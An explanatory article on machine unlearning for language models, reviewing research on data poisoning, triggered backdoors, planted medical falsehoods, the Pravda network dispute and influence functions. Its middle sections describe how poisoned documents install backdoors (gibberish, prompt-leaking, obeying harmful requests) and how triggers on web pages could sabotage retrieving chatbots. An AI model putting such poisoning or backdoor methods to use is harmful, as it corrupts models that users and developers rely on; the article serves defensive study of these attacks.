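# Unlearning as a defence against toxic, hateful and false outputs in language models

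## What unlearning means and what it is asked to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training data, or behaviour learned from that data, no longer affects its output. It began as a way to honour deletion requests and to repair security software that an attacker had misled. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to remedy bad answers. For example, a model may insult a person who wanted advice about clothes. It may invent a birthplace and career for a minor historical figure; a fluent but false answer like this is called a hallucination, whatever its cause. It may also repeat a false claim about a medicine that somebody planted in its training text, a form of sabotage known as data poisoning.

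A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, and repeats the step. The computation runs through many layers, and the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next are called hidden activations. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, which training sets by gradient descent. For each passage, the training program computes the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. It then calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next passage. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen body of text, and developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant.

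A training document is therefore not stored in any one place in the model. Training on it changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and later documents change the same parameters again. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nobody can find a training example in the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. A developer can instead delete it from the training data and train a new model.

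### The retraining standard

The strict definition of unlearning builds on exactly that possibility. Let $D$ be the training set and $F$ the forget set, the examples whose influence is to go. Training from scratch on the rest, $R = D \setminus F$, yields the model that would have existed had $F$ never been there. Exact unlearning is any procedure that starts from the model already trained on $D$ and arrives at the same result. Since training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), two runs on identical data give two different models, and so the comparison has to be between distributions. In the notation of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the requirement is

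$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ a model trained on $R$ alone, and $\mathcal{L}$ the probability distribution over the parameters that each procedure may produce. In practice, developers meet this requirement by retraining.

Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie close together. One chooses a measure of distance and a tolerance $\tau \geq 0$, and requires

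$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau.$$

The distance may compare parameters, or it may compare behaviour, say the answers to a fixed collection of prompts. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it demands that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

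and the same with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, and an inspection of the model gives very little indication of whether $F$ was ever in the training data.

The term "machine unlearning" and the comparison with retraining both date from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that software should be able to forget records completely and quickly. Their motives included privacy and polluted training data, so poisoning has been part of the subject from the start. Another motive was annoyance at unwanted news. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a quiz show, and his phone kept showing him news about the show after he had deleted the search.

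Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that they depend on the training examples only through a small number of sums. A simple malware detector, for example, may use counts of how often each feature occurs in malicious and in harmless programs. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the counts that included it and recomputes the probabilities. The result is identical to a detector retrained without that program. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and unlearning less than a second. Cao and Yang defined "completeness" as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems make the same prediction. This standard concerns the data's effect on the model, not the accuracy of its predictions, so a model can meet it perfectly and still give bad answers.

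Little of this speed carries over to language models. For iterative algorithms such as gradient descent, Cao and Yang suggested subtracting the record's contribution and resuming training on the remaining data until it converges. This cut the average number of rounds from 42 to 2.4 for a detector of malicious PDF files, but it takes a lot of computation when the remaining data run to trillions of tokens. Other exact methods structure the original training run so that a deletion requires repeating only part of it, but Bogen and colleagues note that this structure can't be added to a model already trained without it.

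The standard may also not be well defined for models trained in stages, as nearly all current language models are, first on general text, then on instructions, then on safety examples. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two models trained on the same data in different orders, then put through the same unlearning procedure, which used only gradients computed on the forget set. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the two models' predictions diverge exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so both cannot end up close to one retrained model. They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders and unlearned one of the datasets. In the smallest Llama model, under the simplest method, the average log probability of the targeted responses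 fell by between 5.3 and 7.9 when the forget set had come early, and by 0.18 when it had come last.

This difficulty is real but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not apply to methods that also use retained data. "Retraining" could also be defined as repeating the same stages in the same order without $F$, which would give each model its own reference. However, a method that receives only the finished model and the forget set does not have information about that order.

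### From deleting records to stopping behaviour

Eight years after Cao and Yang, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) used the word "unlearning" differently. Its forget set consists of prompts that invite bad answers, paired with those answers. The unlearned model should respond to these prompts as differently as possible from the recorded answers, and to ordinary prompts much as before. A model's utility is how well it still does everything outside the unlearning request. Yao, Xu and Liu state that they do not aim to match a retrained model. The examples also don't have to come from the training data. They can come from user complaints or from testers who try to provoke bad answers, because each example stands for a kind of behaviour and the effect should extend to similar prompts outside the set.

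The standard for success shows how far this is from deletion. The paper's core method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the bad answers. In one trial, it left a small open model, OPT-1.3B, answering offensive prompts with only blank space. Yao and colleagues regard blank or irrelevant output as acceptable. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer, but it requires paying for examples of good answers. They argue that a developer with little money should first stop the harm. That may well be sensible, but retraining without abusive text would give a different result, because the model would presumably still say something about the subject of the prompt.

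Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make the fullest case for this wider usage. They define unlearning as eliminating the influence of an "unlearning target", which may be a set of documents or a concept, together with the associated capabilities. They argue that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as the benchmark, and that the training examples behind a fault are often impossible to locate. They also point out that someone who wants a model to stop producing Harry Potter material wants it to stop whether it learned the plot from the novels, blog posts or newspapers, so deleting the novels alone would not be enough. They say the influence of particular data is often what matters for intellectual property, while the capability is the more practical target for safety.

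Much of the field has taken the same approach. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They dropped the comparison with a retrained model in favour of a looser goal, that the model should no longer retain the content of the forget set but should keep everything else. They class unlearning as negative alignment, the part of a developer's work that prevents undesirable outputs rather than encouraging good ones.

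### Suppression, removal and the dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that only deleting a precisely specified forget set, measured against retraining without it, should be called unlearning, and that most methods now given that name do something else. Gradient ascent and related methods suppress likelihood, making insulting words less probable. Some methods obfuscate representations by scrambling the hidden activations that certain prompts produce, so that the answer comes out confused. Knowledge editing writes a new association over an old one, and refusal training teaches the model to decline. Inference-time filters screen inputs or outputs while the model is in use and leave its parameters unchanged. These methods may all be worth using, but none of them generally produces a model that matches one retrained without the forget set.

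The label matters because it affects the evidence. In many tests, a model counts as having forgotten if it fails to reproduce a reference answer. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score, although a model retrained without the data might have answered some of them using other sources. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions from a rival's system. After "unlearning", it no longer answers the questions in that dataset, but it may still solve hard problems of the same kind. If it gained that ability from the forbidden data and a retrained model would lack it, the data still influences the model.

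Unlearning can mean suppression or removal. Suppression makes an output unlikely while the model keeps what it needs to produce it. Removal takes out the influence or the capability itself, so that ordinary tests and further training do not quickly bring it back. *SoK* (2025), a survey that sorts methods by which of the two they are meant to achieve, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice, since thorough removal often means altering all the parameters and is hard to guarantee even then. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for training data only, and they stress that removing data and preventing outputs can each happen without the other. A model may still hold a suppressed phone number in its parameters, and a model retrained without that number may still generate it because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

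The two camps agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Liu and colleagues doubt that prompts and filters produce genuinely unlearned models, and they want forgotten material to withstand deliberate attempts to extract it. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added a qualifier and tied it to a stated guarantee and baseline. When retraining is impractical, they allow a declared substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before $F$ entered training.

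A claim that a model has forgotten known data probably doesn't mean much without a retrained model to compare it with, so the strict view seems right for deletion. That comparison is less suitable for abusive answers. A model retrained without any of the abusive posts in $D$ would have read fewer insults, but it might still produce them, and the developer wanted them to stop. The wider usage has the right goal in this case, but it provides no model to compare with. The evidence must then come from tests of whether the behaviour comes back, and a number of published methods have failed them.

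### Which faults come with a forget set

The planted falsehood comes closest to the strict definition. Somebody put particular documents into the training data, so a forget set exists even if the developer can't find all of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the usual situation, in which the developer has found only part. If $S_m$ is the manipulated data and $S_f$ is the portion identified, the effectiveness of retraining without $S_f$ depends on the fraction $\alpha = |S_f|/|S_m|$. Retraining is the best available remedy when $\alpha$ is 1, but when $\alpha$ is lower, the undiscovered poison stays in the retain set and the model learns the fault again.

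In experiments on image classifiers with 1 per cent of the training data manipulated, retraining failed to remove the damage even when 80 per cent of the manipulated examples had been identified. An approximate method called Selective Synaptic Dampening did better against a backdoor, an attack in which the wrong answer appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. It removed the effect with a tenth of the manipulated examples known, though overall accuracy fell noticeably, and it failed completely against swapped labels. It is not known whether the same proportions hold for language models, but the reasoning does not depend on images. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the general point that the retrained model is no longer the gold standard when some of the poisoned data is unidentified. *Delta-Influence* (2024) offers some hope of finding more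 of that data. It describes a way to trace poisoned examples from as little as one affected test case, and retraining without them undid several kinds of attack.

Unlearning may suit some hallucinations better than others. Yao and colleagues treat hallucination as wrong facts that the model learned in training, and where that is the cause, there are, at least in principle, documents to forget. But a model may also invent answers because it was trained on too little information. In that case no document is at fault, and removing more data could make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues concede that a correctly retrained model may hallucinate more about the forgotten subject, but they reply that unlearning was never meant to guarantee factual accuracy.

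Developers have to decide what counts as abuse before they can assemble a forget set for it. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the problem with bomb-making, where "forget harmful behaviour" might cover only step-by-step instructions or might include much ordinary chemistry. The same problem arises with insults. A slur can be the same string of tokens in a court judgment, a novel's dialogue and a message to a stranger, and a developer has to choose which of these the model should still be able to write. Two developers with different policies would collect different examples for the same model, and retraining it without either set would not show which policy was right.

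## What poisoned training data does to a model's answers

Data poisoning can affect a model's answers in three ways. It can plant a falsehood that the model may give to anyone who asks the relevant question. It can install a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. It can also do general damage, making the model worse at tasks unrelated to the attack. A developer can look for planted falsehoods by asking ordinary questions about the subject, and for general damage by running standard benchmarks, but neither check is likely to expose a backdoor whose trigger the developer does not know. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, also separates misinformation from triggers, and warns that standard tests may not distinguish a compromised model from a sound one.

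Most of the laboratory evidence comes from four studies, which measured several different effects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied only backdoors. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested three backdoors and a set of planted falsehoods. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) tested planted false medical claims. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) measured how long a model retains absurd claims as its training continues.

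| Study | Behaviour the poison was meant to cause | Trigger | Largest model (parameters) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish; switching to German; obeying harmful requests | Yes | 13 billion | Disorder of the text; share of triggered prompts that produce the behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish; leaking the prompt; obeying harmful requests | Yes | 7 billion | Share of gibberish, leaked or unsafe output |
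| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons; product preferences | No | 7 billion | Which of two supplied answers is likelier |
| Alber and colleagues | Harmful medical claims | No | 4 billion | Manual review of generated passages |
| Sun and colleagues | Recall of absurd claims | No | 24 billion | Prediction of the claim's keywords |

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, which implied that large models are safer because they train on more text. If an attack needs 0.1 per cent of the data, an attacker has to supply a billion tokens to poison a model trained on a trillion. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their absolute number.

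They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

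To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability a model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. Coherent prose has a low perplexity and random tokens a very high one. An increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion model, yet they worked about equally well on both.

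The much-quoted figure of 250 documents is for triggered gibberish, not false facts. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Other backdoors, such as one that overrides a model's refusals, can often be measured only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more documents. A planted falsehood might, because an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, whereas a false claim about a common drug competes with many accurate documents about it.

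Two smaller sets of experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

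The Pythia experiments had one exception. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and when poisoned examples filled a large part of a batch, the model had to see more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, so a model learns less from the same examples when they are packed into fewer batches. This may also explain why clean data dilutes the poison so little, since clean batches do not reduce the number of poisoned updates.

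Clean data does seem to matter when it comes after the poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the experimenters had mixed in the poison. They had only three such runs and drew no general rule from them. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later instruction and safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which asks whether pretraining poison can make an AI agent carry out a harmful action, says they showed this, but their October 2025 paper lists it as an open question. Applying the constant number to models trained on trillions of tokens is also an extrapolation, since the largest training set in the experiment had 260 billion.

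### What survives safety training

Zhang and colleagues had studied persistence a year earlier, with much more poison. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most experiments, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of this text, or 100 million tokens. They then applied two standard stages of later training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example conversations. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They called an effect persistent if it was still measurable after both stages, compared with unpoisoned models.

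The gibberish backdoor persisted almost completely through SFT and DPO. Poisoned models still produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was as coherent as that of clean models. A second backdoor also survived. It made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose instructions that a company wants to keep private. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction attempt did from a clean model.

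The backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests did not measurably persist through safety training. With the trigger present, a safety classifier's ratings did not differ consistently between poisoned and clean models. By contrast, safety training failed to remove backdoors in the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), but those researchers had inserted them by fine-tuning after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger still changed their models' answers drastically and often made them incoherent, sometimes with hints of unsafe content. They suggest that their models, which had little pretraining, may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might retain the behaviour.

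For planted falsehoods, they wrote 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller, and 50 comparisons between competing products. Each had 40 differently worded questions for the poisoned data and 10 others for the test. For a test question $q$, the attack succeeded if

$$p(y^{+} \mid q) > p(y^{-} \mid q),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the planted answer and $y^{-}$ its opposite. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models preferred the planted answer in more of the comparisons than clean models did, for both facts and products. One 7-billion model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and supplied false areas for both states. No trigger was involved, so any user who asked could have received this answer.

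That is the most direct evidence that planted falsehoods can outlast safety training. However, the measure only compares two prepared answers, and a model may prefer the false one yet write something else when it answers freely. The dose was also very large, about a million tokens for each of the hundred comparisons if they shared the budget equally. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for gibberish, which persisted when they poisoned 0.001 per cent of the data, so their work does not show how little poison would plant a false belief.

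They argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of the training data. According to an earlier estimate, a well-timed attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia just before somebody copies it for training. Wikipedia supplies 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose design they used, so an attacker could poison about 0.27 per cent of the total through Wikipedia alone. False comparisons in ordinary English would probably also pass the usual quality filters, which look for problems such as toxic language or leftover web-page code.

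### False medical claims and standard benchmarks

Alber and colleagues tested the effect of planting falsehoods that could injure someone. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. First they sorted its parts by how easily an outsider could insert misinformation. They classed legal opinions and PubMed's research papers as stable, and general web pages, GitHub and open discussion sites as vulnerable. PubMed supplies most of The Pile's medical content, but web pages supply a significant part. Names of specific drugs were among the rarest medical terms, which may make them easier targets because fewer accurate documents mention them.

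Alber and colleagues report that replacing just 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with misinformation made it more likely to spread medical errors. They trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each, and 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. In the heavier attacks, they replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training text with false medical articles. The models then completed short openings about the risks, treatment or diagnosis of a condition, and the researchers reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand.

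In a training set of 104.7 billion tokens, that share is about a million tokens, or some 1,750 articles of the average length used in the medical study. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. One person could produce either amount, but the medical study does not show that the number of poisoned articles needed stays constant as models grow. Its models were also plain text predictors, so their completions do not show how much misinformation would remain after the further training a commercial assistant receives.

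Standard benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team is based. The researchers used a test of predicting the last word of a passage, one of everyday reasoning, and several sets of medical questions, including some from licensing exams. The benchmarks probably failed because exam questions cover all of medicine and few of them touch the poisoned claims, so a model can pass and still be wrong about one vaccine.

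This also means that the poison did no general damage that the benchmarks could detect. The other pretraining studies had similar results. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences on general tests, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept their ordinary abilities. The attacks are designed to avoid obvious damage, which would reveal the poison. Good scores before and after unlearning therefore give a developer very little evidence of whether the poison was there or has gone.

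As a remedy, Alber and colleagues built a fact-checker for the model's output. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a drug, "treats" and a disease. The program then looks for each statement in a database of 416,302 accepted medical relationships among 21,706 concepts, and flags any it cannot match as potentially harmful. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its accuracy depends heavily on the database, because it can flag a true statement that the database lacks. Another medical database the researchers tried contained only about 11 per cent of the true, harmless relationships in their test. Like any filter on outputs, the checker also leaves the falsehoods in the model. Later attempts to remove the effects of such poisoning from a model's parameters have had mixed results.

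### Which planted facts last longest

A falsehood planted early in training might fade as the model learns other things. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how quickly this happens during fine-tuning. They wrote five short passages that contradict common knowledge, including one claiming that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky, and made at least 200 paraphrases of each. Every passage had a few odd keywords, such as "gnomes" and "tomato". For comparison, they also wrote a mundane version that used the same keywords in sensible sentences and a jumbled version with the words in random order. While training an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, they occasionally inserted one of these passages, then stopped inserting it and tracked how often the model still predicted the keywords.

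The model still recalled keywords from the absurd claims after 10,000 further updates, but forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. Ten presentations were enough for it to retain some keywords, since forgetting was rapid at first and then levelled off. The absurd claims also lasted in models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters and with three different fine-tuning datasets. Sun and colleagues describe an intermediate level of novelty at which a claim is surprising enough to be remembered but orderly enough to be learned.

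It is not clear where real disinformation falls on this scale. A wrong dosage is much more plausible than a sheep in the sky, so it might fade sooner. But when Sun and colleagues used simpler false facts with one-word answers from an existing dataset, the model retained them for thousands of updates after 100 insertions. One document probably has less effect in a normal training run than in this experiment, because most of the experiment's batches contained only two examples. The measure is also narrow, since completing a planted passage with the right keyword is easier than producing the claim in answer to a question.

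The absurd claims also affected answers on other subjects. After learning the false claim that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, the model used the number 79 for mammals' running speed and the distance they travelled. Sun and colleagues call this priming. It is a limited kind of general damage, and a forget set containing only questions about where mammals came from would not cover it.

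Their remedy depends on how the model stores these claims. When they cancelled the largest 20 per cent of the parameter changes caused by a claim, the model no longer predicted the keywords at all. When they cancelled the smallest 90 per cent instead, it still remembered the claim. A small group of large changes therefore carried the memory, and these changes pointed in almost entirely different directions from those of the ordinary training. Sun and colleagues used this to thin out the updates during training. Every $\tau = 500$ steps, they replaced the parameters $\omega_t$ with

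$$\omega_{t-\tau} + \Delta\omega \odot M, \qquad \Delta\omega = \omega_t - \omega_{t-\tau},$$

where $M$ is a mask that keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. At the end they applied the same thinning to the total change over the whole run. When they discarded the smallest 85 per cent, recall of the planted keywords fell almost to zero, while performance on the ordinary task was largely unaffected. The result held whether the false claim appeared once in 800 steps or about once in 25.

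Discarding small changes erases the memory even though it is held in large ones, probably because ordinary training over the same 500 steps produced even larger changes and the mask ranks them all together. The method's great advantage is that nobody has to know which documents are false. But it works on a model while the poison is arriving, so a developer who receives a finished model without earlier saved versions cannot apply it in this form. It also cannot tell a false claim from a true one, so it might erase a true claim that appears in only a handful of documents, such as a newly discovered side effect. The experiments do not test this.

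### The dispute over the Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network began in April 2022 and published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but it has few readers. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The non-profit American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that the articles were meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

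NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based network (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, but six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real when asked why he had done so.

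Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8 per cent. Nearly all of those 34 came from Copilot, and only four used the citation to support the falsehood.

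They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from their own questions about obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. In their view, a chatbot with a search engine cites Pravda when it finds nothing better.

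The two headline rates, 33 and 5 per cent, measure different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to elicit misinformation, and another third took the false claim for granted. Alyukov and colleagues asked a neutral question, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and no answer to it cited a Pravda site, according to the appendix to their study, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. The citation rates are much closer, at 12 per cent (56 of 450 answers) for NewsGuard and 8 per cent for Alyukov and colleagues. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how the questions were worded and the answers scored.

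NewsGuard's result is a fair warning about what a chatbot may say to someone who already believes a rumour, but it is weak evidence of grooming. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of them had no direct link to a Pravda story. Pravda copies its material from other outlets, so those answers may have drawn on the originals. The Harvard Kennedy School journal's study has a small sample, and its authors acknowledge that somebody could deliberately fill a data void. They think this unlikely here, because Pravda translates everything in bulk and does not concentrate on neglected subjects. But a campaign that publishes enough will fill some voids without aiming at them. The position of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is that some of these failures are accidental and others result from deliberate seeding. In an informal check by the University of Technology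 Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested when asked in November, though two questions do not establish a trend.

### Planted or retrieved

Neither audit establishes whether the falsehoods were in the models' parameters. Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The software copies text from the search results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from it. Fetching a false article this way does not change any parameters, and the next user may get a different answer if the search returns a different page.

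Some of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly came from articles that chatbots retrieved while answering, rather than from training data. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Two weeks is far too short to collect an article as training data, train a large model on it and release the model. NewsGuard says that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", but later in the same report it explains grooming as the saturation of training data.

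Unlearning cannot stop a model from retrieving falsehoods through web search. Even after exact unlearning of every Pravda article, the model could still find the articles online. The remedies are to exclude or downgrade unreliable sites, warn users when reliable sources are scarce, and publish accurate material on neglected subjects. A developer could also train the model to be more sceptical of doubtful sources, but that would be teaching it a new skill rather than unlearning.

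A simple first test is to ask the same question many times with search switched off. If the false answer no longer appears, it probably came from the search results. If it still appears, the cause lies in the model, but this does not prove poisoning, because unpoisoned models also invent answers. The developer would then have to find training documents that make the claim and compare the model with one trained without them.

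Falsehoods that a chatbot retrieves from the web can later enter training data, when a developer collects the same pages for the next training run. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that used Pravda sites as sources, so the network's claims can reach one of the most widely used training texts. A retrieved page can also set off a backdoor that is already in the model. Zhang and colleagues mention that a publisher could use the gibberish attack this way, by putting the trigger on its own web pages so that a chatbot that retrieved them would produce nonsense. Unlearning could in principle remove the model's response to the trigger, but the trigger would stay on the page.

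## Choosing the examples to be forgotten

A developer can build a forget set by collecting bad answers, or by tracing a bad answer to the training documents behind it. The better method depends mostly on the type of bad answer. Abusive language occurs in so many documents that tracing one insult to its sources would achieve little. A planted falsehood comes from particular documents, so retraining can remove it only if somebody finds them.

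### Collecting bad answers

Yao and colleagues collect the examples to be forgotten, treating reports from users and red-team testers as samples of a concept such as harmfulness. For their experiments on harmful answers, they took pairs of prompts and answers from the existing PKU-SafeRLHF collection. They held back some pairs to test whether unlearning also changed the answers to prompts outside the forget set.

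A sample can represent a concept only if it covers the concept reasonably well. User reports probably contain many crude insults and few polite ones, because people notice the crude ones. Red teams find what they think to look for. A developer who relies on either source may end up with a model that no longer swears but still argues politely that some ethnic group can't be trusted.

### What an influence function estimates

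The direct way to learn whether a document caused an answer is to retrain the model without it, but testing ten million documents this way would take ten million training runs. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the result from the existing model. The classical tool is influence functions, which come from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

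Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ was trained on $N$ documents, and let one document $z$ count for slightly more in the training loss:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. An influence function gives the rate at which the trained parameters change as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero. For the loss on a bad answer $q$, the influence is

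$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the parameters move, and its inverse accounts for how retraining would readjust the other parameters. A strongly negative $I$ means that more weight on $z$ would make the bad answer more likely, so $z$ is a candidate for the forget set.

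The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that makes $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. Older methods avoid storing it by using an iterative calculation that often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with much smaller matrices. Fitting these matrices still takes time. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports 1.2 hours for a toy model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. The calculation also needs a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of queries and narrowed the candidates by word overlap, but they could still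 search only a fraction of the training text.

Influence functions have often predicted the effect of actual retraining poorly, which matters for unlearning. This is because the formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, while real training stops earlier and has many equally good end points. Grosse and colleagues instead treat influence functions as estimates of how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to $z$ while its parameters and other outputs stayed close to where they are. They leave open how well this captures the document's effect during training.

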